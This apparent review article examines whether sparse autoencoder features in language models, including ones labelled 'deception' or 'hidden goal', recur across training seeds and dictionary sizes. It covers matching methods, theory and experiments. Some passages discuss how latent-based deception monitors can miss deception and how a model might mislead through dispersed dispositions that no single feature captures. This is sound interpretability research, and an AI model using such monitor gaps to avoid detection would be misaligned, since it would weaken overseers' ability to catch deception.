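# Do safety-relevant sparse autoencoder features persist across training seeds and dictionary sizes?

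## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how two dictionaries are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into a long list of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, inspect these units and name them. Some of the names are relevant to safety, such as "deception", "refusal", "harmful persona" or "hidden goal". But part of the list changes if researchers retrain the SAE with a different *seed* (the number that fixes its random starting weights) or a different number of units. A unit named "deception" may therefore be evidence about the language model, or only about one training run of the SAE.

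### From activations to latents

A language model turns each token of text (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and modifies that list layer after layer. The list at a given layer is that layer's *activation*, a d-dimensional vector h. Researchers can interpret an activation one coordinate, or neuron, at a time. Early work found neurons that responded to a single recognisable thing, but many neurons do not, so no single label fits them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls a neuron *polysemantic* when it responds strongly to distinct concepts and influences the model's behaviour on each of them.

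The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. On this view, the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so each feature gets a direction rather than its own coordinate. These directions are nearly perpendicular, and every neuron contributes to many of them. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

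An SAE searches for such directions. Its encoder turns h into m nonnegative numbers, and its decoder uses those numbers as weights in a sum of m directions that should come out close to h:

z = σ(Eh + e)

ĥ = Dz + b = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. A *latent* is a row of the encoder matrix E together with the corresponding column dⱼ of the decoder matrix D. The row detects something in the activation and the column writes it back. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes this as a detective encoder and a generative decoder. The number m is the *dictionary size*, or width, and is normally several times d. A *feature* is the property of the text or the model that researchers take a latent to represent. Much of the literature uses "latent" and "feature" interchangeably, but Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different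 Features*, distinguish them because two SAEs never share a latent, though each may have a latent for the same feature.

In the original design, the ReLU SAE, training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises total activation, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Counting the active latents would be a more direct measure of sparsity, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Penalising the total has its own problems. The loss could fall with no gain in sparsity if every zⱼ shrank and every decoder column grew to compensate, so training fixes the columns at length one. Even then the penalty pushes down the values of latents that ought to be on, an effect known as shrinkage.

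Later designs change the rule for which latents stay active. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and zeroes the rest, with k commonly between 32 and 150. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the Bk largest values across B tokens, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that a token's latent values do not depend on the other tokens in the batch. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, leaving values above it unchanged and zeroing those below. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies this design to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, penalises the number of active latents directly and uses an approximate gradient because the true gradient of that number is zero almost everywhere.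 An SAE's *configuration* is its architecture, seed, width, sparsity, training data and layer.

### How a latent gets its name, and what steering adds

Training gives each latent a direction but no name. The simplest way to name a latent is to run a lot of text through the model and read the excerpts on which the latent fires most strongly. People can't do this for millions of latents, so a language model does the reading. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), an explainer model receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description called the *automated label*. A scoring model then receives the label and a mixture of activating and non-activating excerpts, and classifies each excerpt as one or the other. Its accuracy is the *detection score*. With equal numbers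 of each kind, guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

The label depends heavily on which excerpts the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that showing it only the top examples often produced specific labels that missed the rest of what the latent responds to, while sampling evenly across all activation strengths sometimes produced labels too broad to be useful. A latent labelled "deception" from its strongest excerpts may mostly activate on something much milder. A high detection score also doesn't guarantee that the language model has learned the concept. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights and still obtained high detection scores.

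A label also describes only what goes along with a latent's activity. To find out what the latent does, researchers *steer*: they add a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation while the model is running,

h′ = h + αdⱼ

and compare the output with and without the addition, a comparison that *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) treats as a direct causal test. Another version clamps zⱼ to a chosen value whatever the encoder computed.

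A latent's label often doesn't match its effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that, in Gemma 2 models, latents whose activating text fits a concept can be poor at steering towards it, and that latents scored on their effect on the output do much better. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite case, a latent that made Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation even though the text that activated it had no simple description. Barez and colleagues therefore ask for more than one intervention. Removing the latent should remove the concept, activating it alone should produce the concept, and the effect should be limited to that concept.

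Steering is also less precise than the formula suggests, because decoder directions overlap. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) points out that if two directions have a cosine similarity of c (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones), adding α of the first also adds about αc along the second. Similarly, a latent from a different SAE at cosine 0.7 to the original gives 70% of the push along the original direction. Successful steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but many nearby directions may also be able to. A large push in any direction might also disturb the model, so *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) includes random directions of matched strength as a control.

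### Matching latents across two dictionaries

Suppose someone trains the same SAE twice with different seeds. Latent 4,012 in one has nothing in particular to do with latent 4,012 in the other. Paulo and Belrose explain why with a thought experiment: shuffle the rows of the encoder, shuffle the columns of the decoder to correspond, and the SAE computes exactly the same function with the same features under different numbers. The comparison has to go by content, and the usual choice is the decoder direction:

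cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For scale, the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 0.09 for 128 dimensions and under 0.02 for 4,096.

The quick method matches each latent in SAE A to the latent in SAE B with the highest cosine similarity. The average of these similarities is the *mean maximum cosine similarity*. An early blog post, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, plotted the individual similarities for SAEs on a tiny transformer and found two peaks, one near 1 and one near 0.3. The similarities in the lower group looked almost exactly like those of random vectors. The method's weakness is that it can match several latents in A to the same latent in B.

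One-to-one matching rules that out. It looks for the pairing π, using each latent once, that maximises the total

cos(a₁, b_π(1)) + cos(a₂, b_π(2)) + … + cos(aₘ, b_π(m))

and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible order. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, express the same idea as a distance: reorder one dictionary to bring it as close as possible to the other and measure the gap that remains. The gap is zero only if the two contain the same directions.

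A made-up example with three latents on each side shows how the methods can disagree.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Comparing by index (A1 with B1 and so on) gives an average of 0.37, which is meaningless. By nearest neighbour, A1 and A2 are both paired with B2, and A3 is paired with B1, for an average of 0.87. The best one-to-one pairing is A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, which has a total of 2.45, against 1.85 for the next best, and an average of 0.82. If a pair needs a score of 0.7 to count as a *match*, all three latents in A have a match by nearest neighbour, but only two do under one-to-one pairing, because A2 is paired with B3 at 0.60. The nearest-neighbour result also depends on which dictionary one starts from, since only two of the three latents in B have a match in A. Neither method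 is wrong about A2. A1 and A2 both resemble B2, as one would expect if A used two latents to cover something that B covers with one.

For SAEs of equal size, the two rules match nearly the same latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of latents matched under each rule and found an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets. When the SAEs differ in size, one-to-one pairing must leave some latents without a partner, so nearest-neighbour scores are the more natural choice.

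The 0.7 cutoff is a convention with some evidence behind it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted latents from a larger GPT-2 SAE into a smaller one. Latents whose highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction because they carried something new. More similar latents tended to worsen it by duplicating what was already there. For Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, they instead chose a cutoff of 0.4 after exploratory analysis. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance but still fairly lenient. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so two latents that each match a third can be perpendicular to each other.

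Paulo and Belrose apply a stricter test. They pair features once by encoder rows and once by decoder columns, and count a feature as shared only if both pairings give the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. The cosine threshold matters because, as Ghosh and colleagues note, the two pairings can agree on a partner that is only moderately similar. By this test, two seeds of a 131,000-latent SAE on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues retrain an SAE with many seeds and estimate each latent's *reappearance probability*, the fraction of the other SAEs that contain a match for it. They call a latent *stable* at 95% or more and *unstable* at 5% or less.

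All of these comparisons use direction, but two latents might be the same in other senses. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) list several: the inputs that activate the latents, their effects on the model's output, and their written explanations. They prove that direction and activation pattern can vary independently. Two latents can write the same direction without ever firing together, and two that always fire together can write perpendicular directions. If the output depends linearly on the activation, the similarity of two latents' effects equals the similarity of their activation patterns multiplied by the cosine between their directions as they appear in the output. Latents that never fire together therefore have an effect similarity of zero, however similar their directions are.

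One latent can also match another more fully than the other matches it. In a small model of children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues compared two latents from different seeds that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method distributes each latent's share of the total squared activation over the latents of the other SAE. Almost 99% of one latent's share went to the other, but that covered only 55% of the other's share. Averages over many latents are less sensitive to how the latents are matched. On the image model CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ranked dictionary-learning methods by their consistency across seeds and got the same order whether it matched latents by direction or by their activity on 50,000 images. This is reassuring for comparisons of methods, but less so for claims about a single latent labelled as safety-relevant.

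### What can happen to a named latent on retraining

Take a latent labelled "deception" and train a new SAE with another seed or another width. There are four possible outcomes:

1. The latent returns. The new SAE has a latent with nearly the same direction, and ideally it also fires on the same text and has the same effect under steering.
2. It returns as several narrower latents. This is *feature splitting*, typical of larger dictionaries: Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as characters) that gave way to three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. In the related problem of *feature absorption*, a general latent stays silent where a more specific one has taken over, as when a "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short".
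3. Only its *subspace* returns, meaning the set of directions that a group of latents can build in combination. Suppose one SAE has a latent pointing equally along three perpendicular directions, and another SAE has a latent for each of the three. The cosines are all 0.58, so nothing matches, yet the three together rebuild the first exactly. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, which almost never reappear one by one, do span regions of activation space that recur across seeds.
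4. Nothing returns: no latent, no group of latents and no subspace.

A latent is an *artifact* in the strong sense only when one configuration produces it and no other reasonable configuration recovers anything corresponding to it. A single failed match cannot establish this, because the second SAE may have missed something real. Paulo and Belrose found latents with good detection scores in one run that had no counterpart in another. To show that a latent is an artifact, researchers need to retrain repeatedly and search for matching groups of latents and subspaces as well as single latents.

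The mention of a "deception feature" in a language model is a claim about the model, but the evidence is usually one latent in one SAE. If the latent recurs in other SAEs, the claim doesn't depend on one training seed, though the label and the causal effect still need their own tests. If the latent splits, a monitor that uses only one of the resulting latents will miss the deception that activates the others. If only the subspace recurs, the model may well represent something relevant to deception, but the labeled direction is one arbitrary choice among many, and a monitor would do better to read the whole subspace. If nothing recurs, the claim was about the SAE rather than the language model. Claiming that a model has no deception feature because nobody found one is even weaker when the search covered only one dictionary, since another run might have contained the feature.

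## Theory and synthetic data: when two dictionaries should agree

Two SAEs that differ only in their seed are trained on the same activations with the same loss, so they will learn the same latents if that loss has a single best dictionary and training finds it. For a real language model, there are reasons to doubt both conditions.

### The agreement theorem

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about when two training runs converge on the same latents. One SAE trains on N activations and the other on a random fraction q of them. The *sample loss* of an SAE is its average loss over its own training activations, and the *population loss*, R, is its average over the whole distribution those activations come from. For any fixed q above zero, the gap left between the two dictionaries after the best reordering shrinks to zero as N grows, for encoders and decoders alike, provided that four assumptions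 hold:

1. *Common objective.* Both runs use the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity rule and loss, and give each kind of activation the same weight.
2. *Statistical consistency.* With enough data the sample loss approaches the population loss, for every possible setting of the SAE's parameters at once.
3. *Optimisation consistency.* Training gets ever closer to the lowest sample loss that any SAE could reach.
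4. *Identifiability.* All SAEs with the lowest population loss have the same encoder and decoder directions, up to reordering, and any SAE with clearly different directions has a clearly higher loss.

The proof is short. Let a be the largest difference between sample loss and population loss, and let η be the amount by which training misses the best sample loss. Moving from population loss to sample loss costs at most a, imperfect training costs η, and moving back costs at most a again:

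R(trained SAE) ≤ R(best SAE) + 2a + η

By the fourth assumption, an SAE whose directions are at least ε away from the best ones has a population loss at least Δ(ε) above the minimum. Once 2a + η falls below Δ(ε), the trained SAE's directions must be within ε of the best ones. The same is true of the other run, so the two runs' directions are within 2ε of each other.

The theorem compares amounts of data, but its argument also applies to seeds. If both runs get all the data and differ only in their starting weights, the first assumption holds automatically and the second doesn't depend on the seed, so agreement depends on the last two. Those two nearly assume the conclusion, since two runs will find the same dictionary if there is one best dictionary and training always finds it. The theorem's contrapositive is more useful, because it implies that at least one assumption has failed if two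 runs still disagree when data is plentiful. The inequality shows that runs can also disagree when an assumption only nearly fails. When many different dictionaries have almost the same loss, Δ(ε) is tiny, so a small training error can lead the runs to different dictionaries.

The assumption of a common objective is safe when only the seed changes, but not when the width, sparsity or architecture changes. Training an SAE with 16,000 latents is a different optimization problem from training one with 65,000, so the theorem does not cover that comparison. Selecting the training data can also break the assumption. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations for diversity instead of at random, the average length of the training vectors from Gemma 2 2B rose by 19% to 29%.

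Statistical consistency is plausible for common features but less so for rare ones. In a run of 500 million tokens, a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens appears about fifty times. Features for hidden goals or deliberate deception may well be this rare, since ordinary web text contains few examples of a model doing either. The share of strictly matched latents was also still rising with data across the budgets Ghosh and colleagues tested, so approaching the theorem's limit may take much more data in practice.

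### Why training may miss the best dictionary

Optimisation consistency is harder to defend, because the SAE loss is not convex. In a convex function, a point halfway between two minima is also a minimum. Swapping latents 1 and 2 in an optimal dictionary gives a second dictionary with the same minimal loss, but the loss is higher halfway between the two. There, both latents are the same blend of two features, so they can't represent the features separately.

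Relabelled copies of a dictionary are harmless, since matching undoes the relabelling. But regions of higher loss can also separate dictionaries that differ in more than their labels. Suppose the activations contain three features, A, B and C, and the SAE has three latents. One run gives each feature its own latent. In another, two latents start near A and stay there, and the third covers a blend of B and C. Reaching the better solution requires moving one of the first two latents from A to B, but a small step in that direction may not reduce the loss, so gradient descent leaves the latent near A. The starting weights determine which solution the SAE reaches.

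*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the loss as piecewise biconvex, with spurious minima. Biconvex means that finding the best decoder is a convex problem when the latent values are fixed, and so is finding the best latent values when the decoder is fixed, as long as the set of active latents doesn't change. Solving for both together is not convex. In TopK SAEs, there is also the problem that a latent that never makes the top k receives no gradient and goes dead unless a special loss revives it.

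An older result is partly reassuring. *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) proves that, when data is built from a known dictionary, the gradient of a ReLU autoencoder's loss is very small in a neighbourhood of that dictionary, and its experiments suggest a local minimum there. However, the paper also notes that no theory at the time showed that the other stationary points resemble the true dictionary at all, and training from a random start could end at any of them.

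Some apparent disagreement between dictionaries comes from unfinished training. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy model with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. When each input was 99% zeros, about 82% of the features still seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features produce gradients less often, so they take more steps to settle. The toy model is not an SAE, but an SAE trained on rare features has the same problem, so two runs that stop early may differ only because neither has finished training.

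### Whether there is one best dictionary

Even with perfect training, the fourth assumption remains. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE design as nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give approximately the same decoder and the same latent values for each input, up to reordering and changes of sign. This is a weaker requirement than finding the "true" features, which nobody can check in a real model. If runs disagree, at least one is wrong about the true features, but runs that agree could all be wrong in the same way.

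The definition mentions latent values as well as directions because a shared dictionary doesn't guarantee shared values. Take four latents in a plane, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1)/√2 and d₄ = (1, −1)/√2. Then the activation (3, 1) has at least three exact descriptions that use two latents each:

(3, 1) = 3d₁ + d₂ = 2d₁ + √2 d₃ = 2√2 d₃ + √2 d₄

A TopK loss with k = 2 is the same for all three. A penalty on total activation is lowest for the middle one, which has a total of 3.41, compared with 4 and 4.24 for the others. Nelson and colleagues prove a more general result that for some dictionaries, every accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. Two SAEs could therefore have perfectly matching decoder directions and still detect the feature in different texts, which is the difference that matters when a latent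 is used to monitor for deception.

A classical condition from compressed sensing, the *restricted isometry property*, rules such ties out. It requires that the decoder roughly preserve the length of sparse codes:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

If two codes z and z′ gave the same reconstruction, D(z − z′) would be zero, and for δ below 1 the left-hand inequality would force z and z′ to be equal. A dictionary with thousands of latents has too many possible combinations to check the condition for all of them. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data, and prove that the latent values are then nearly identifiable, given sufficiently varied data.

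The variety condition is hard to meet, partly because it requires two inputs to sometimes share one particular latent and no other. A hierarchy makes this impossible for some latents. If a "greyhound" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does, any two inputs that share the first also share the second. Nelson and colleagues name three more obstacles in ordinary SAEs. Latent values can't be negative, so the dictionary often uses two latents for a direction and its opposite. Nobody knows whether trained dictionaries meet the isometry condition. The encoder is little more than one matrix multiplication, so it may be too simple to find the best sparse code even when one exists.

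Some theorems show that the true features can be recovered, but under conditions that real activations probably don't meet. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable even when their number is unknown and exceeds the number of dimensions, but it assumes a cap on how many features each activation contains. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a large enough SAE can fully recover the true features when they are extremely sparse, in the limit where an activation almost never contains more than one. By contrast, practical SAEs keep dozens of latents active per token.

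### What three hypotheses about features predict

Whether identifiability is even a reasonable hope depends on what a language model's features are like. Three hypotheses lead to different expectations.

| Hypothesis | With a new seed | With a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of atoms | The same latents, apart from training failures | Missing latents appear, old ones stay, and change stops when the list is complete |
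| Multidimensional concepts | Different latents that span the same subspace | More and narrower latents over the same subspace |
| No privileged decomposition | Agreement on a few strong directions and no reason for it elsewhere | New divisions with no natural stopping point |

The first hypothesis is that the model has a fixed set of basic directions, or atoms, which each SAE recovers with more or less success. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) defend it in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*. They prove that SAEs with a threshold activation can identify such atoms, and in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models they find sets of directions that explain 99.9% of the variance with a "stability" of 99.8%. Stability here measures how well combinations of atoms can be told apart at a given sparsity, so it is evidence that a dictionary gives unambiguous descriptions, not that another seed would return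 the same dictionary. They also find that identification works only when the SAE is large enough for its data, which they attribute to more data containing more atoms. If so, the set depends on the data as well as the model, and is less fixed than the hypothesis suggests.

Hu and colleagues also object to ordinary cosine similarity. Applying an invertible linear map to a model's final activations and undoing it in the next matrix leaves the outputs unchanged but can change the angles between directions. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, but doubling the second coordinate lowers it to 0.45. They extend the argument to all layers, though the normalisation steps in a real transformer allow far fewer such maps. The objection matters for borderline matches such as the pair in the example, which passes the usual threshold before the doubling but not after. Near-perfect matches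 are unaffected because parallel vectors stay parallel under any such map.

*Multidimensional concepts.* The second hypothesis is that many concepts vary continuously and occupy a curve or surface rather than a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls these shapes manifolds and finds them in Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, colours, temperature and age. The shapes also affect the model's behaviour. Gradually moving the activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's output probabilities smoothly. A set of latents can cover such a shape in many equally good ways, so two seeds may give different latents without either run being wrong.

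Under the third hypothesis, *no privileged decomposition*, many useful directions exist, but the model's whole computation does not break down into a list of them. One argument for this is that concepts have no natural level of detail. "Dog" could be one feature or a hundred, one per breed. At the extreme, an SAE could have one latent per training activation, which would reconstruct every training activation without explaining anything about the model.

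A wider SAE can learn combinations of features in place of the separate features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions of length one, and every input is a coloured shape. An SAE with six latents describes a red triangle as "red" plus "triangle", with a total activation of 2. An SAE with nine latents can use a single "red triangle" latent, which points along (red + triangle)/√2 and has an activation of √2 (about 1.41). The penalty on total activation therefore favours the nine combinations, even though the model uses six directions. The cosine between "red triangle" and "red" is 0.71, so a nearest-neighbour match at a threshold of 0.7 would count all nine combinations as features that persisted from the smaller SAE.

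Another argument is that information can be implicit in how a system works without being represented anywhere in particular, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A chess program that searches hundreds of positions may reliably choose the better of two moves without storing the reason in any internal variable. Some steps in a computation, such as updating a loop counter, may also have a clear role but no simple description in terms of the input. Similarly, a language model could mislead people through many small dispositions, with no single direction for deception. In that case, no choice of seed or dictionary size would produce a deception latent, and failing to find one would be poor evidence that the model is honest.

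These predictions are hard to test against each other. If latents eventually stopped splitting as SAEs grew, that would not settle whether there is a fixed list of true features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives properties of the best dictionary without assuming any true features, and finds that splitting can still stop, with a final dictionary that clusters the data along rays. A subspace that recurs while its latents change is better evidence, and it favours multidimensional concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues found recurring subspaces, which Ghosh and colleagues interpret as multidimensional concepts whose latents vary because the choice of directions is ambiguous, rather than because of noise.

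### A concept on a circle

The simplest multidimensional concept varies around a circle, as the time of day does. It contributes (cos θ, sin θ) to the activation, where θ is the hour expressed as an angle. Because latent values can't be negative, representing every point on the circle takes at least three latents. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, every point is an exact combination of the two nearest directions.

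Rotating all three latents by the same angle keeps the reconstruction exact and, if all hours are equally common, leaves the average total activation unchanged, so every rotation has the same loss. In the terms of the agreement theorem, Δ(ε) is zero for these directions and identifiability fails completely, so no amount of data or training will make two runs agree.

How different the runs look depends on the number of latents. The worst case is a second run whose latents fall exactly midway between those of the first:

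| Latents | Spacing | Offset of second run | Best cosine | Match at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 60° | 0.50 | No |
| 4 | 90° | 45° | 0.71 | Yes |
| 6 | 60° | 30° | 0.87 | Yes |
| 12 | 30° | 15° | 0.97 | Yes |

At the worst possible rotation, the second run fails the threshold with three latents, so every latent looks like an artifact, but with four every latent looks reproducible. Yet the plane is identical in all eight dictionaries, and each contains all the information about the hour. If the rotation is random instead, three latents pass about 76% of the time, because a match needs an offset below 45.6 degrees out of a possible 60. Four or more latents always pass. The match rate can therefore rise just because an SAE covers the concept more finely.

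Real concepts are usually less symmetrical. Days of the week fall into seven clusters, so a latent is likely to align with one of them. Bhalla and colleagues find latents that respond to individual days. The more evenly values are spread, the more freely latents can rotate.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for an SAE to cover a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents represents every point on the manifold. In *shattering*, each latent represents its own region. In *dilution*, many redundant latents overlap, and no small group of them represents the whole manifold. They tested SAEs on artificial data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs came closest to capture when they kept about four latents per input, and did worse with fewer or more.

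On Llama 3.1 8B, they trained five SAE architectures at several widths and sparsities and found dilution, in which an SAE spreads a concept over many latents. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a shape well past the number of dimensions it occupies. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that represented the final digit, firing every ten years, and others that represented the decade. The experiments compare architectures and sparsities rather than repeated runs, so the claim that dilution also explains disagreement between seeds is an inference from the geometry.

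In the same work, Bhalla and colleagues tested whether cosine similarity and four other measures could identify latents that belong together. They took the top three latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tried to recover the groups. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed. Two latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions and never fire together, yet they describe the same concept. The two measures that worked best used firing patterns. One was how often a latent fires given that another does, and the other was a statistical model borrowed from physics that separates direct links between latents from their general tendency to fire. With the statistical model, the researchers also found a group of latents for scientific uncertainty that they had not been looking for.

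### Tests where the true features are known

SAEs are hard to judge mainly because nobody knows a real model's features, and synthetic data removes this obstacle. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate activations from a list of known directions, so the fixed-list hypothesis is true by construction. They regard the benchmark as a minimum standard, since an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model.

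The standard version has 16,384 features. About two thirds belong to trees in which a feature can fire only when its parent does, and some features fire far more often than others. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on it, each with 4,096 latents, using five architectures at seven sparsity levels. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine between learned and true directions was between 0.56 and 0.79. SAEs recover the features imperfectly even when a fixed list exists, so disagreement between seeds is weak evidence against such a list. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports worse recovery on a different synthetic set-up, where SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered 9% of the true features.

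Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which use a more powerful encoder that chooses latents one at a time, reconstruct better by exploiting the overlap between features without learning the features themselves. Better encoders may therefore not be enough to make SAEs identifiable.

Chanin also scored each SAE by whether its latents fire when the corresponding features are present. As an SAE keeps more latents active, the match in direction stays high, but in most architectures the match in firing declines once the number of active latents passes an optimum. Someone who chose an SAE by its directions alone could therefore end up with latents that point the right way but fire at the wrong times.

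Chanin's audit was mainly meant to check the standard benchmarks in the SAEBench suite against these known answers. Two of them test causal claims of the kind researchers make about safety features. *Spurious correlation removal* deletes the latents tied to an unwanted attribute and measures how much less biased a classifier becomes. *Targeted probe perturbation* deletes the latents tied to one class and checks that only that class is affected. At its usual setting, the first benchmark gave a perfect SAE, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Scores on the second had essentially no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE matched the true directions. Scores on both can fall as an SAE trains for longer.

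Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, did much better. With a single latent, its correlation with the direction match was 0.70. But with 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, regardless of how well its directions matched. So an SAE's latents can detect a feature very accurately even if none of them points along it.

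The seed also affects benchmark results. Chanin trained four variants of one architecture on Gemma 2 2B with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants with any confidence, and on nine of the 34, a different variant scored best with each seed. The synthetic test could not include automated labels, because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

Bal tested whether a latent whose direction matches a true feature does anything when that feature is present. The toy model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, dropping the 10 least important and representing the other 22 well. Bal trained two 128-latent TopK SAEs on its activations, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately degraded one with k = 13, and paired each of the 22 features with the latent closest to it in direction. Bal then presented each feature on its own, deleted the paired latent and measured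 the change in the model's output. A latent is *causally inert* if it never fires for its feature, so that deleting it changes nothing.

In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 paired latents (77%) were inert, compared with 2 of 22 (9%) in the good SAE. The abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90, but the body of the paper doesn't support this. The 17 are the best available matches, many of them poor, and the paper reports only one above 0.90, at 0.92. When Bal retrained both SAEs with fully deterministic software, 18 features in the degraded SAE passed the threshold, and 3 of their latents (17%) were inert. The good SAE again had 2 of 22. The failure rate for latents that actually match is therefore closer to 9% or 17% than to 77% in this toy model.

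The two inert latents in the good SAE matched their features at 0.9997 and 0.9998, so those failures were not borderline cases. The toy model stored features 1 and 8 as exact opposites on a single axis, and the SAE learned one latent for that axis. The latent fired on every sample of feature 1 but never on feature 8, since latent values can't be negative. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, as is common when scoring recovery, so the latent counted as a match for both features.

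Keeping the sign in the comparison would remove this error, because feature 8 would have a cosine of −0.9997 and no match. But two seeds could still both learn the latent for feature 1, match each other perfectly, and both miss feature 8. Steering is also misleading here, because the direction controls feature 8 but a monitor that reads the latent would never detect that feature. When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, which it can never reach by itself, feature 8 rose about 310 times as much as the other features did on average.

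Cosine similarity was still informative. Among latents that fired, its correlation with the log precision of the deletion effect was 0.86 in the good SAE but only 0.47 in the degraded one, where an auditor would need it more. These figures come from one tiny model and one deterministic run per SAE. Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 hand-written concepts and a looser threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those seven latents was inert. A single latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The audit gives an example of the problem in a real model, but it doesn't establish how common the problem is, because it had only seven matches at one layer and Bal had to estimate each concept direction from a few prompts.

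## Experiments that retrain with a new random seed

The most direct way to find out how much of a dictionary depends on its seed is to train the same SAE several times on a real language model, changing only the seed. Paulo and Belrose did this with TopK SAEs of 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained the SAEs on the output of the sixth layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Every run used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's own training data, in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights.

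Keeping the order of the training examples fixed rules out one explanation for any disagreement, since gradient descent can reach a different solution when the order changes. The experiment probably understates how much two SAEs from different research groups would differ, because those groups would rarely use identical data.

### Two runs on identical data

The average cosine was 0.72 for latents that had the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings, and 0.33 for those that had different partners. Under the strict test, which requires the same partner in both pairings and both cosines to be at least 0.7, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same fraction, so the low figure doesn't come from forcing each latent to have its own partner.

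EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, explained in an earlier blog post why it chose a cutoff of 0.7. The cutoff excludes more than 99% of the latents whose two pairings disagree. But it must also exclude many latents whose pairings agree, since those average only 0.72. The unshared 58% therefore includes both latents with no real counterpart and latents with a loose one. EleutherAI also tested a more lenient rule on a 131,000-latent SAE, requiring only that the two pairings agree, and over 30% of the latents still failed.

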